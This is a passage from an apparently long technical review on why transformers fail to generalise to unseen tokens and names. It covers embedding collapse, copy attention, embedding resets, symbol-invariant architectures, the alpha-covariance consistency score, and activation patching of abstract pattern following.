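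Theorem 4.1 shows that, in the limit of infinitely long vectors, the loss on the unseen token does not fall at the start of training for any learning rates that keep the training loss falling at a finite rate. The detailed calculation gives a slight rise when the network uses position vectors. The position vector is the same in every example, so training links it to the outputs A, B and C, and that link is just as active when the input is D.

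With n training tokens instead of three, D's score would be about ns/d, so it depends on the number of tokens relative to the length of the vectors. In the experiments, two-layer transformers with longer embeddings were worse at copying unseen tokens.

### One extra number per head

Boix-Adserà and colleagues fix this with a parameter b, which changes $W_V W_O^T$ to $W_V W_O^T + bI$ in each head. This adds $b\,(w_x \cdot w_j)$ to the score of token j. The added term is about b if j is the input token and about 0 otherwise, for D as well as for A. Training on A, B and C increases b, which helps every token in the vocabulary. The parameter a similarly helps with finding matches, but it affects where a head attends rather than what it passes on.

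To prove that this works (Theorem 4.2), the researchers start every b at zero and train nothing else. The loss on unseen tokens then falls from the start. In their equations it falls exactly as fast as the training loss, at a rate of

$$H\,\eta_b\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^2$$

where H is the number of heads, $\eta_b$ the learning rate for b and m the size of the vocabulary.

The shortcuts in a standard transformer add a position's own vector to its output, while a positive b lets a head copy a vector from another position. In `R="F"; A="Z"; print(R)`, the network has to write F at the end of the program, far from where F appears. A head with a positive b can attend to F and copy its vector there unchanged. Transformers with the extra parameters learned this kind of program from less data.

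Both theorems describe only the first instant of training, in networks with infinitely many heads and infinitely long vectors. A loss that starts out flat or falling may not stay that way. There is some reason to expect that longer training won't fix the standard design. In *How Transformers Learn In-Context Recall Tasks?*, the error of ordinary one-layer models on unseen answers grew without limit.

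### What training does to tokens that are never the answer

Training a language model makes the right next token more probable. Let h be the vector that the last layer produces, and $p_i$ the probability the model gives to token i. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η adds $\eta(1-p_i)h$ to the output vector of the right token and subtracts $\eta p_i h$ from the output vector of every other token. A token that occurs in no training example is never the right next token, so training only subtracts from its output vector.

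This lowers the scores of unseen tokens, so the network learns not to output them. Each step also moves all the unseen tokens in the same direction, because h is the same for all of them.

Lazić and colleagues prove a result about how training can lead to embedding collapse, which leaves all unseen tokens with nearly the same vector. Take two unseen tokens, let v be the difference between their vectors, and let λ be the strength of weight decay. One step of gradient descent turns v into

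$$(1-\lambda\eta)\,v \;-\; \eta\,\overline{(p_j-p_i)\,h}$$

where the bar stands for an average over the training examples. By the mean value theorem, $p_j - p_i$ equals $p\,(h\cdot v)$ for some p between the two probabilities. If h is never longer than r, and p now stands for the highest probability that either token gets on any example, then

$$\|v_{\text{new}}\| \le (1-\lambda\eta+\eta r^2 p)\,\|v\|$$

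The two vectors move closer together whenever $r^2p$ is smaller than λ. Most transformers satisfy the condition on h, because a rescaling step called layernorm limits the last vector's length. As the network learns that these tokens are never the correct answer, p approaches zero. If λη is 0.001 and p is negligible, each step shrinks the distance between the two vectors by 0.1 percent. About 37 percent of the distance remains after 1,000 steps, and less than 1 percent remains after 5,000.

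The condition on p is stricter than it needs to be. For a vector of 1,024 numbers, layernorm gives a squared length of about 1,024 (if the network does not rescale it further), so with λ = 0.001 the condition requires p to be below one in a million. But if one of the two tokens has a higher score, it also has a higher probability, so the step lowers its score more and the gap narrows. The bound has a plus sign only because the proof uses the size of this term and ignores its direction. With a small learning rate, the distance shrinks by at least the factor 1 − λη whatever p is.

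### Why the vectors collapse under AdamW

The lemma covers plain gradient descent, but most transformers are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Lazić and colleagues trained networks with AdamW and measured the cosine similarity of the token vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Unseen tokens became much more similar to one another than familiar tokens did, especially in networks with layernorm before the output. The collapse happened even without weight decay, and stronger weight decay made it worse.

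The lemma alone cannot explain this. In the main experiments, the weight decay λ was 0.001 and the learning rate η was at most 0.0001. If the learning rate multiplies the decay, as it usually does in AdamW, decay would remove at most about 10⁻⁷ of the distance at each step, or about half a percent over all 50,000 steps. Weight decay alone also cannot raise the cosine similarity, because it shrinks both vectors by the same factor and leaves the angle between them unchanged.

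A more likely cause is the shared push away from h, although Lazić and colleagues did not test this. Suppose two unseen tokens start at (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0, and training moves both by (3, 3). They end at (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a similarity of 0.96. The distance between them is unchanged, but it is small compared with the shift they share.

Plain gradient descent would make this push tiny, since it is proportional to $p_i$. Adam, however, divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients for that weight, so a token with tiny gradients can still take steps of nearly full size. A 1,024-dimensional vector of length 1 has entries of about 0.03. At a learning rate of 0.0001, about 300 full steps in one direction would move each entry that far. The drift would be slower than this because h varies from example to example, but it would have 50,000 steps to build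 up.

Research on ordinary word vectors supports this explanation. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) tracked a transformer's embeddings during training on Wikipedia text and found that those of the rarest 20 percent of tokens degenerated first, followed by the rest. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) trace the drift to the optimizer. The gradients of all the token vectors add up to zero at every step, so plain gradient descent leaves the average vector where it is. Adam enlarges the steps of rare tokens more than those of common ones, so the steps no longer cancel and the average moves away from the origin.

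They tested this on language models with 125 to 760 million parameters. With standard Adam, the average vector was 63 to 82 percent as long as a typical token vector. When they gave all tokens the same scaling, the figure dropped to 1 to 3 percent. Their version of Adam applies no weight decay to the embeddings, which is consistent with the collapse at λ = 0. They did not study tokens missing from training altogether, so applying their result to unseen tokens is an inference.

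### Logic problems with new names

Collapse matters most when a problem contains several new names. Lazić and colleagues tested this with logic problems such as the following:

- Rules: if A and B then C; if B then A.
- Facts: B.
- Question: is C true?

The network has to write out its reasoning before it answers. It starts from the fact B, applies the second rule to get A, then applies the first rule to get C, and answers yes. If no rule gives anything new and the queried statement is still unproven, the answer is no. Each problem had 5 to 20 names and up to 40 rules, and about half of the answers were yes.

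The networks had 10 layers, embeddings of 1,024 numbers and 60 to 75 million parameters. They trained on 12.8 million fresh problems, 256 at a time for 50,000 steps. Only the reasoning and the answer counted towards the loss, because networks that also had to predict the random questions did worse and made up more of their reasoning. The researchers trained networks with 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 names, and took the new names from the 100 tokens they had kept out of training. Each test used 2,048 problems.

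They also added "copy attention", eight heads that can only copy. An ordinary head transforms the vectors it collects, and later layers transform them again, so a new name's vector may not reach the output in a recognisable form. A copy head takes a weighted mix of the original input embeddings and adds it to the last layer's output. If the head puts nearly all its weight on one token, that token's score rises, even if the token never occurred in training.

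Copy attention develops the idea behind b, which makes a head copy from the same positions it attends to for other purposes. Copy heads instead have their own query and key matrices, so the network can select what to copy separately. The copied vectors bypass the fully connected layers.

All versions of the network did well on familiar names. Their results on new names depended on copy attention and on how the researchers treated the token vectors:

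| Token vectors | Standard transformer | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | fails with one new name and with all names new | handles one new name after training on 9,600 names, but fails when all names are new |
| Frozen at their random starting values | generalises | generalises, with higher accuracy or from fewer training names |
| Reset to random values every 100 steps | generalises if training has enough names | generalises |
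| Reset every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps only | fails soon after the resets stop | generalises, except after training on 150 names |

### Why one new name is easier than several

With one new name in a problem, the copy heads only have to distinguish it from familiar names. Collapse doesn't prevent this, because it moves the new token's vector towards those of the other unseen tokens, not the familiar ones. To write the name, the network must also pick the right token out of the 100 unused ones. Their scores will be close, but among vectors of equal length, a vector's dot product is highest with itself, so the right token can still come first.

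When all the names are new, attention also has to tell the new names apart. Suppose that a head looks for one name, that the score for a correct match is 4, and that scores are proportional to the similarity of the vectors. If the problem contains one other name, the head's weights depend heavily on how far the two vectors have collapsed:

| Cosine similarity of the two names | Scores | Weight on the right name |
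|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 4 and 3.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.98 | 4 and 3.92 | 0.52 |

In the last row, the head takes almost equal amounts from both names, so it no longer reliably selects the right rule or the right name to copy, and a logic problem can contain up to 20 names. Training on more names doesn't stop the 100 test tokens from collapsing, and copy attention failed here at every level of variety.

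A head can compensate by making its scores more extreme. If it multiplies them all by 10, a similarity of 0.9 gives scores of 40 and 36, and the weight on the right name is back at 0.98. In some networks with copy attention, Lazić and colleagues reset the vectors only for the first 10,000 steps. The unseen tokens then collapsed again, to a similarity of about 0.9, yet the networks still solved problems in which every name was new. The researchers believe something similar happened here, with the networks attending sharply enough to tell the names apart.

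### What freezing and resetting cost

Freezing keeps the vectors of all tokens nearly perpendicular and prevents training from pushing the unseen ones down, so its success fits both explanations of the failure, that the network learns not to write unseen tokens and that it cannot tell them apart. The researchers had expected freezing or resetting only the vectors of the names to work better than doing so for the whole vocabulary, including words like "if" and "then". It worked less well, and this remains unexplained.

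In ordinary language, token vectors hold useful information about what words mean, which frozen random vectors lack. Lazić and colleagues trained small language models with 4 to 16 layers on C4, a large collection of web text. Frozen random vectors made the models' predictions considerably worse. Copy attention improved predictions slightly, most clearly in small models and early in training.

The idea of resetting came from research on adapting language models to new languages, where it is called "active forgetting". Anand and colleagues applied it to unseen tokens. In their main artificial task, a small transformer receives a sentence such as "dog is happy" and a query, "dog", and has to produce "happy dog dog". If the query is "happy", the right answer is "happy happy happy". The network has to work out whether the query is a noun or an adjective, then write the matching pattern of words.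 This task requires the network to write out new tokens, although Lazić and colleagues describe this earlier research as not covering tasks that require copying.

With ordinary training, success on random new vectors peaked early and then fell to zero. When Anand and colleagues reset all the embeddings every 1,000 steps, success became nearly perfect and stayed there. Each reset erased what the network had stored about individual words, so it could no longer rely on that information, but it also could not keep useful knowledge about common words.

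They therefore tried "temporary forgetting", which stops the resets after a certain number of steps. The network then stored facts about common words in its embeddings but still used the sentence to interpret rare and new ones. This helped most when a few words made up most of the training data. On the rarest words in that data, the network almost always failed after ordinary training but was nearly perfect after temporary forgetting. When the resets stopped too early, the network kept its ability to interpret words from the sentence only some of the time.

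In the logic experiments, temporary resets failed without copy attention. This result and that of Anand and colleagues come from different tasks and networks, and Anand and colleagues searched for the best reset schedule for each dataset. Lazić and colleagues tried resets every 100 and every 1,000 steps, for either 10,000 steps or all of training. Resetting for longer might have worked for their standard transformer, but a logic problem also requires many correct copies in a row, so small errors in writing names do more damage.

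### Why the ability can appear early and then vanish

Networks with copy attention also showed this pattern. Early in training, networks trained on 600, 2,400 and 9,600 names all copied a single new name correctly into their reasoning. By the end of training, only the network trained on 9,600 names could still do this. Each name appears 16 times as often with 600 names as with 9,600, so the network has far more opportunity to learn something specific about each one.

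Anand and colleagues' analysis of embeddings suggests how such learning interferes with the general rule. During ordinary training, the vectors of nouns and adjectives separate into two clusters, far from random vectors. The network lost its ability to handle new vectors at about the time when a simple classifier could first distinguish nouns from adjectives by their embeddings alone. With repeated resets, no clusters formed and the network kept this ability.

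In these tests, the researchers replaced words with freshly drawn random vectors, which were untrained and so could not have collapsed. The problem was instead that training had changed the familiar vectors, and the rest of the network had adapted to them. Collapse can therefore be only part of why resetting helps, though Lazić and colleagues argue that it is the explanation. Resetting prevents both problems because it keeps unseen vectors distinct and familiar ones random.

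The training data also affects whether the network learns the rule at all. Anand and colleagues made 10 percent of the words ambiguous between noun and adjective, so a network relying on memory alone would get some of them wrong. Without any ambiguous words, the network never learned to use the sentence to tell nouns from adjectives. Even when half of the words were ambiguous, a network trained in the ordinary way still lost this ability on new vectors. Increasing weight decay tenfold had little or no effect.

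The same loss occurs in a larger language model, on a task where the model doesn't have to write the new name. Anand and colleagues gave Pythia-1.4B, an open model with snapshots from throughout its training, syllogisms of this form:

- All X are Y.
- All Y are Z.
- Therefore, all X are ...

An answer counted as correct if the model preferred Z to Y. Y and Z were always familiar letters, but in the harder version X was a random vector. Accuracy rose until it was nearly perfect when X was also a familiar letter, but when X was a random vector, accuracy rose early in training and then fell below chance. Having learned not to output unseen tokens cannot explain this failure, because the answer is familiar. The below-chance score also means the model systematically preferred Y. It may have repeated what followed X the first time, which would require it to recognise X but not to follow the argument.

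GPT-2 large (about 774 million parameters) did even worse, with an accuracy of 0.02 on new vectors compared with 0.933 on familiar letters. Anand and colleagues then trained it further on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps. At each step they replaced about 10 percent of the tokens with random vectors, and afterwards restored the original embeddings. Accuracy on new vectors rose to 0.927, while accuracy on familiar letters hardly changed, at 0.923. Further training on the same text without random vectors left accuracy on new vectors far below chance.

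The training text contained no syllogism exercises, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to solve them. Training taught it to apply this to a vector unlike those it had already learned. The method also avoids the main drawback of freezing and resetting, because the model keeps its trained embeddings. But it is a single demonstration on one simple form of argument, and it doesn't show whether the model could also write a new name.

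### Unused tokens in Gemma 3

Lazić and colleagues also looked for collapse in the 99 unused tokens of the Gemma 3 models, which use the same vectors for input and output. They compared these tokens with 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens in the versions trained to follow instructions:

| Model size | Numbers per vector | Average similarity, unused tokens | Average similarity, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
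| 1 billion | 1,152 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 2,560 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12 billion | 3,840 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27 billion | 5,376 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The unused tokens are more alike than the ordinary ones in every model, but much less so in the larger models. The versions without instruction training show the same pattern, with similarities between unused tokens falling from 0.79 to 0.29. Two names with a similarity of 0.24 are still easy to tell apart. So, at least for these tokens, only the smallest model shows a collapse as severe as the one in the logic experiments.

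The researchers then trained the smallest model on logic problems with 80 names. In some runs the names were unused tokens, and in others they were English adjectives or letters. The model reached about 90 percent accuracy in under 500 steps with adjectives or letters, but needed about 5,000 steps with unused tokens. At 128 problems per step, it needed under 64,000 problems with adjectives or letters and about 640,000 with unused tokens.

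The test problems used the same 80 names as the training problems, so this experiment measures how quickly the model learns to use new tokens, not whether it generalises to unseen ones. Collapse may explain the delay, but so might the model's earlier training, in which the adjectives and letters had appeared many times, with letters often used as variable names. A run in which the unused tokens started from fresh random vectors would separate the two causes.

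Some collapse may also happen when developers train a pretrained model to follow instructions. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, the tokens that became more alike during this stage were often web-page tags and symbols from non-Latin scripts. The similarity of one pair of tags rose from -0.044 to 0.273. Lazić and colleagues suspect the instruction data contains few or no such tokens, but they could not check this. They doubt the change does much harm.

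### Names made of several tokens

A new name made of familiar tokens avoids these problems. Every token has a trained vector and has been a correct output many times, so the network can write any of them. In their preliminary study of such names, Lazić and colleagues generated up to 1,000 names of each length by imitating the letter patterns of common English words. They used half of the names for training and half for testing, and made sure every letter appeared in the training half.

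The networks tended to cut longer names short, which shows that copying a name of several tokens has its own limits. The network has to write one token, track its position in the name, write the next token and stop where the name ends. On names of five or six letters, networks sometimes repeated the same set of names in a loop.

These errors may affect deployed models too. Lazić and colleagues note that typical mathematics datasets use short variable names, which a tokenizer will rarely split into more than three tokens. Three of them, working with others, had earlier found that large models also cut names short in a similar way. When two long names begin with the same letters, the network also has to track the one place where they differ. Errors on such pairs suggest that its internal vectors for the two names become too similar, even though those for the individual letters remain distinct.

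## Transformers built to ignore names

Freezing token vectors, resetting them and adding the parameters a and b all make it easier for a network to apply a rule to new names. But each name still has its own vector, so one name can affect the answer differently from another. Some researchers have redesigned the network to prevent this, with designs that range from encouraging equal treatment of names to guaranteeing it.

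### Passing on relations and withholding the items

The Emergent Symbol Binding Network, an early design from 2020 by Webb and colleagues, passed the same-or-different test after training on only two characters. Its two parts, an encoder and a controller, are connected only through a memory. The encoder turns each picture into a vector, and the controller produces the answer without ever receiving those vectors.

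At each step, the memory stores the picture's vector with a key written by the controller. When the next picture arrives, the network compares the new picture's vector with the stored ones. The controller receives a mix of the keys, weighted towards the best match, and a number for how close the match is. After one picture there is only one key to return, so only the closeness number shows whether the second picture is the same. The controller therefore receives almost the same input for CC and AA, as long as the encoder gives different characters different vectors.

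This network scored at least 95 percent on new characters in all four of Webb and colleagues' tasks, even with the fewest possible training characters. This was partly due to a step that rescales the vectors within each problem. The researchers used this step in every network they compared, and all of them generalised worse without it.

Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, brought the idea to transformers. An ordinary attention head compares tokens and then hands over a mix of vectors computed from those tokens. In their module, the Abstractor, a head compares tokens in the same way but hands over a mix of labels, which in the simplest version stand for positions. If the last position of ABA puts weights of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 on the three positions, the head outputs

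$$0.49\,s_1 + 0.02\,s_2 + 0.49\,s_3$$

where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the labels. With the same weights, CDC gives exactly the same output. The weights still come from trained query and key matrices, however, and these can respond differently to different names. The Abstractor therefore encourages equal treatment without guaranteeing it.

*The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) describes the principle these designs share, which is to pass on the relations between items but not the items themselves. A network that passes on only relations cannot write out a name or use a word's meaning. *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures* (2024) therefore combines ordinary and relational attention heads in a Dual Attention Transformer.

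In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) trained such networks on 10 million words of English. The best one scored 70.66 percent on a grammar test, compared with 68.16 percent for the best standard transformer. Accuracy was highest when 6 of the 12 heads were relational. The two kinds of network also differed in other ways, such as their starting weights, and the test did not involve unseen names.

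### Random vectors for names

Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol (2024), in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, keep the vectors but stop training from attaching anything lasting to a particular name. Each name's vector has two parts. All names share the first part, which the network learns. The second part is random, and the program draws it again at every training step. For example, two names might have these vectors:

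- `a`: (0.7, 0.2, 1, -1)
- `b`: (0.7, 0.2, 1, 1)

The first two numbers mark both tokens as names, and the last two distinguish them. At the next step, `a` might end in (-1, 1). Ordinary tokens such as "and" have their own learned first part and zeros in the second. The network uses the same vectors to score its output, so it can also write new names. Lazić and colleagues' resets are similar, but they happen every 100 steps or more and don't give names a shared part.

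The researchers tested this on linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe how facts change over time. A formula might require `a` to hold at the next step and `b` to hold eventually, with the letters serving as names. The network has to write a sequence of steps that satisfies the formula. After training on formulas with at most five names, it solved 90.76 percent of a test set with up to ten. Without scaling the two parts of the vector so that neither dominated, accuracy fell to 29.53 percent.

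Using random vectors for names treats all names alike on average, but the answer to a particular problem can still depend on which vectors are drawn. In a copying test with strings of up to 30 characters, the same trained network made between 0.25 and 0.55 errors per string across ten draws.

### One stream for each name

In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) remove the randomness. In their Symbol-Invariant Transformer, no name has a vector of its own. The network makes one copy of the input, called a stream, for each name in it. In the stream for `a`, one special token (here called THIS) replaces `a`, and another (here called OTHER) replaces every other name.

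Take the formula "a and not b", which the researchers' notation writes as `& a ! b`. The network has to find truth values that satisfy it, and the right answer is `a1b0`, meaning that `a` is true and `b` is false. The two streams are:

| Stream | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| for `a` | & | THIS | ! | OTHER |
| for `b` | & | OTHER | ! | THIS |

Each layer of the encoder, the half of the network that reads the formula, then does the following:

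1. Ordinary attention runs within each stream, using the same weights for all streams.
2. The network combines the streams into one sequence. At `&` and `!` it averages the vectors from the two streams. At position 2 it takes the vector from the stream for `a`, and at position 4 the one from the stream for `b`.
3. Each stream attends to this combined sequence.
4. A fully connected layer, again with shared weights, processes each position in each stream.

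The second and third steps matter because a single stream loses information. In the stream for `a`, both "b or c" and "b or b" become "OTHER or OTHER". The two remain distinct in the stream for `b`, and the combined sequence makes that stream's result available to the other streams.

The decoder, which writes the answer, also has one stream per name, and each attends to the matching encoder stream. To choose the next token, the network scores THIS in every stream, and each name gets the score from its own stream. Ordinary tokens get their average score over all streams.

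Suppose THIS scores 3 in the stream for `a` and 1 in the stream for `b`, while every ordinary token averages less than 3. The network writes `a`, which then appears as THIS in its own stream and as OTHER in the stream for `b`. If the token `1` next scores 4 and 2 in the two streams, for an average of 3, and nothing else scores higher, the network writes `1`. It then writes `b` and `0` in the same way.

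### Why renaming only reorders the streams

Now swap the names, so that the formula is `& b ! a`:

| Stream | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| for `a` | & | OTHER | ! | THIS |
| for `b` | & | THIS | ! | OTHER |

These are the same two streams with their labels exchanged. Because all streams share the same weights, every calculation within a stream gives the same numbers as before. The averages are also the same, since the average of 4 and 2 doesn't depend on their order. The score of 3 now belongs to `b`, so the network writes `b1a0`, which is the old answer with the names swapped. Given `& q ! r`, it writes `q1r0`, even if neither letter occurred in training.

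Işık and Li prove this for any number of names. If $M$ is the network, $x$ the input and $f$ a one-for-one renaming, then

$$M(f(x)) = f(M(x))$$

Only rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can break the equality. Embedding collapse cannot separate familiar names from new ones either, because all names use the same two vectors. In *Renamer*, Ankner, Renda and Carbin had earlier built another transformer that is invariant to renaming. It reduced the error in simulating a computer processor by 24.79 to 52.8 percent. Işık and Li point out that this work did not consider adding names after training.

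The proof guarantees that if the network solves a problem with familiar names, it will solve the same problem with new ones. But the network has not learned that names are placeholders, because its designers specify which tokens are names. It can also give wrong answers, though they will be wrong in the same way under every renaming. The proof does not cover problems with more names than any training example, because these require the network to combine more streams than it did in training.

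### Alpha-covariance

To measure how consistent a model is, Işık and colleagues introduced a score called alpha-covariance. They rename a problem in several ways, collect the model's answers and translate each one back into the original names. If $n$ renamed copies yield $u$ distinct answers, the score is

$$1 - \frac{u-1}{n-1}$$

A model that always gives the same answer scores 1, and a model that gives a different answer to every copy scores 0.

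For example, suppose a model has to satisfy "a or b" and always makes the alphabetically first name true:

| Renamed copy | Model's answer | Answer in the original names |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | a is true | a is true |
| b or a | a is true | b is true |
| a or c | a is true | a is true |
| c or a | a is true | b is true |

The four copies produce two distinct answers, so the score is 1 - 1/3, or about 0.67. Yet all four answers are correct, because making either name true satisfies the formula. A model that always answered "a is false, b is false" would score 1 even though it was always wrong.

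The score depends only on the number of distinct answers and the number of copies. One stray answer among four copies therefore lowers it as much as an even split between two answers. Two distinct answers give 0.67 with four copies but 0.99 with 120.

### Training data with names in a fixed order

Işık and Li tested their network on temporal logic and on propositional logic, where the task is to find truth values that satisfy a formula. They compared it with a standard transformer, one with names shuffled at every training step, and Işık and colleagues' random vectors.

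In one version of the training data, the researchers renamed everything so that names always first appeared in the same order in the answers. The logic was unchanged, but a network could now learn to write particular names in particular places. In another version, they cut the training set from about 800,000 examples to 80,000. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the ordinary test set, with alpha-covariance for problems with five names in brackets:

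| Training data | Network | Propositional logic | Temporal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | standard | 95.62 (76.02) | 98.23 (91.80) |
| Names in fixed order | standard | 41.57 (10.65) | 34.13 (40.91) |
| Names in fixed order | shuffled names | 93.85 (93.23) | 97.96 (98.86) |
| Names in fixed order | random vectors | 93.25 (92.98) | 95.94 (98.29) |
| Names in fixed order | invariant | 98.03 (100) | 98.24 (100) |
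| One tenth of the examples | standard | 63.26 (53.31) | 87.47 (85.64) |
| One tenth of the examples | shuffled names | 57.48 (95.06) | 89.50 (97.82) |
| One tenth of the examples | random vectors | 55.23 (90.18) | 87.32 (94.34) |
| One tenth of the examples | invariant | 70.43 (100) | 93.46 (100) |

The fixed order greatly reduces the standard network's accuracy on propositional problems, to 41.57 percent, while the invariant network reaches 98.03 percent. But most of this gap disappears if the standard network trains on shuffled names. The invariant network is then ahead by about 4 percentage points in propositional logic and 0.3 in temporal logic.

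The invariant network's advantage is clearer when data is scarce. In propositional logic, shuffling and random vectors made answers more consistent but less accurate than the standard network's, probably because a network has to learn from examples that names are interchangeable, which is harder with fewer examples. The invariant network does not have to learn this, and it was the most accurate.

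The comparison may slightly favour the new design. The researchers chose its arrangement of attention layers separately for each task, using validation problems with ten names, but took most settings for the other networks from earlier work.

### More names than in training

In Işık and colleagues' experiments, the networks trained on formulas with at most five names and 35 symbols. On a test set with up to ten names and 50 symbols, the invariant network solved 95.05 percent of the propositional problems, compared with 77.70 percent for random vectors. It also beat a standard network whose training data included formulas with ten names. In temporal logic it solved 90.47 percent, about the same as the other methods. Işık and Li suggest that the difficulty there is reasoning about time, while propositional formulas depend more on how names relate to one another.

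Results from removing parts of the network support this explanation. Without the combined sequence, accuracy fell to 72.35 percent in propositional logic but only to 84.13 percent in temporal logic. In another version, the decoder's streams attended only to the combined sequence, not to their matching encoder streams. This removed the information about which name each stream stood for, and accuracy fell to 28.51 percent in propositional logic and 20.93 percent in temporal logic. The proof still applies to this version, so renaming the symbols does not change its accuracy.

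Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, applied a similar design to Sudoku, where the digits are interchangeable. After training only on 9×9 grids, their network solved 93.73 percent of new 9×9 grids and 95.46 percent of 4×4 grids. Two earlier networks of the same family solved none of the 4×4 grids and could not accept the extra symbols that larger grids need. The new network could accept them and correctly filled 51.95 percent of the empty cells in 16×16 grids, far more than guessing would achieve, but it did not fully solve any 16×16 or 25×25 grid.

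### The comparison with GPT-5.2

Işık and Li also tested GPT-5.2, a general-purpose OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. It received four worked examples per task in its prompt and no special training:

| Task | Correct | Alpha-covariance, 3 names | 4 names | 5 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 99.73% | 42.97% | 29.87% | 1.03% |
| Temporal logic | 86.83% | 81.76% | 82.97% | 77.56% |

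GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 99.73 percent but an alpha-covariance of 1.03 percent. Both scores are possible because a formula can have many correct answers, and only 25.60 percent of GPT-5.2's answers matched the reference answer. The low alpha-covariance means that its answers vary when symbols are renamed, but they can still be correct.

The researchers measured accuracy with GPT-5.2's reasoning switched on, but switched it off for alpha-covariance to save money, so the table doesn't show how consistent the model is when it reasons. They also used 3,000 problems for accuracy and 100 for alpha-covariance.

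The scores also suggest that answers counted as different even if they differed only in the order of their names. Three names can be assigned from five in 60 ways, so a score of 42.97 percent means about 35 distinct answers per formula. But each of the three names can only be true, false or left out, which allows 27 answers. The rest would have to differ in some other way, most plausibly in their order.

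This could explain much of the low score for five names. Suppose a model always finds the same truth values but lists all five names alphabetically. Translating its answers back into the original names gives a different order for each of the 120 renamings, so the model scores 0. The published scores fit this explanation but do not prove it.

On temporal logic, GPT-5.2 was less accurate than the invariant network, which got 98.24 percent even after training on names in a fixed order. GPT-5.2 got 81.45 percent on the test with up to ten names. It is a general model, whereas the small networks had trained on hundreds of thousands of such problems. GPT-5.2 took about 37 seconds per temporal-logic problem, while the invariant network took about 5 milliseconds per propositional problem with ten names.

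On propositional problems with up to ten names, GPT-5.2 answered 99.49 percent correctly, compared with 95.05 percent for the invariant network. The invariant network can close this gap by generating several answers, since a program can easily check whether truth values satisfy a formula. At least one of the network's top 25 answers was correct for 99.54 percent of the problems.

### What exact invariance costs

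Each name adds a stream that needs its own attention calculations. With S names and an input of length L, computation grows in proportion to $SL^2$, compared with $L^2$ for a standard transformer. Going from five names to ten in temporal logic raised memory use from 1.9 to 3.9 gigabytes, while a standard network's use hardly changed. Ten names are manageable, but a long program or proof can have hundreds of variables, and Işık and Li consider the computation prohibitive at that scale.

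The network also cannot output a name that is missing from the input, because each stream comes from a name in the input and a name without a stream gets no score. This doesn't matter for satisfying a formula, since the answer uses only the formula's own names, but it rules out writing a program that needs a new variable or a proof that introduces one. The researchers suggest keeping spare streams for new names, but have not tested this.

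Someone also has to specify which tokens are names, and treating them all alike discards the hints in names such as `electricity bill` and `water bill`, as Işık and colleagues point out.

Developers may not have to train such a network from scratch. Işık and Li took standard transformers already trained on the logic tasks and converted them by using the vector of `a` for THIS and the vector of `b` for OTHER. They left out the combined sequence, which would have needed new weights. After one more pass through the training data, the converted networks solved 70.11 percent of the propositional and 85.91 percent of the temporal problems with up to ten names. Networks of the same design trained from scratch solved 72.35 and 84.13 percent. These were small networks built for one task, and the researchers have not yet converted a large language model.

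## What happens inside models that follow abstract patterns

The Symbol-Invariant Transformer treats all names alike by design. An ordinary transformer isn't guaranteed to do this, so a right answer on new names doesn't show how the network produced it. The network might represent the pattern itself, such as αβα, in a form that stays the same whatever the names are, or it might rely on many partial rules, each tied to certain names, that together cover the test. To tell these apart, researchers change the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and see how this affects its answer.

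### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If the input ends with a token that occurred earlier, the head attends to the token after the earlier occurrence and copies it. After `a q r a`, for example, it predicts `q`. Transformers develop such heads during ordinary training.

This kind of copying depends on a token coming back. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave language models a task in which it doesn't. A prompt contains two complete examples of a pattern and the start of a third, each with its own names:

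- A B A
- C D C
- E F

The right continuation is E. An induction head has nothing useful to copy, because F has not occurred before and the earlier examples contain only the wrong names. The experiments used random English tokens as names, such as `ptest` and `iac`, separated by carets. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, gave the right answer 95 percent of the time after two examples.

### Copying an activation between runs

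Causal patching tests what an activation represents. Researchers run a network on two inputs, copy one activation from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. Yang and colleagues chose inputs that separate a name from its role, meaning the wildcard (α or β) that it fills:

| Run | First example | Second example | To complete | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| αβα | A B A | C D C | E F | E |
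| αββ | B A A | D C C | F E | E |

In both runs, the first example ends in A, the second ends in C, and the right answer is E. Only the roles of these symbols differ. The final A fills α in the αβα run and β in the αββ run.

We can then copy the activations at the final A and the final C from the αββ run into the αβα run. If these activations represent only names, the prediction should not change, because both runs have the same names at those positions. If they represent roles, the network should respond as if its examples followed αββ and give a higher probability to F, the second name in the unfinished example.

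To measure this, the researchers use the scores that the network gives E and F before softmax. If $\ell$ stands for the original scores and $\ell'$ for the scores after patching, the effect is

$$(\ell'_F - \ell'_E) - (\ell_F - \ell_E)$$

Suppose E scores 10 and F scores 6 in the original run, and patching changes these to 9 and 8. The effect is (8 - 9) - (6 - 10) = 3. F has become about 20 times as probable relative to E, since e³ is about 20. The network still answers E, so a positive effect doesn't mean the answer has changed.

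A different pair of runs isolates names. Both follow αβα, but one ends in E F and the other in F E, so the answer has the same role in both runs but is E in the first and F in the second.

### Three kinds of head

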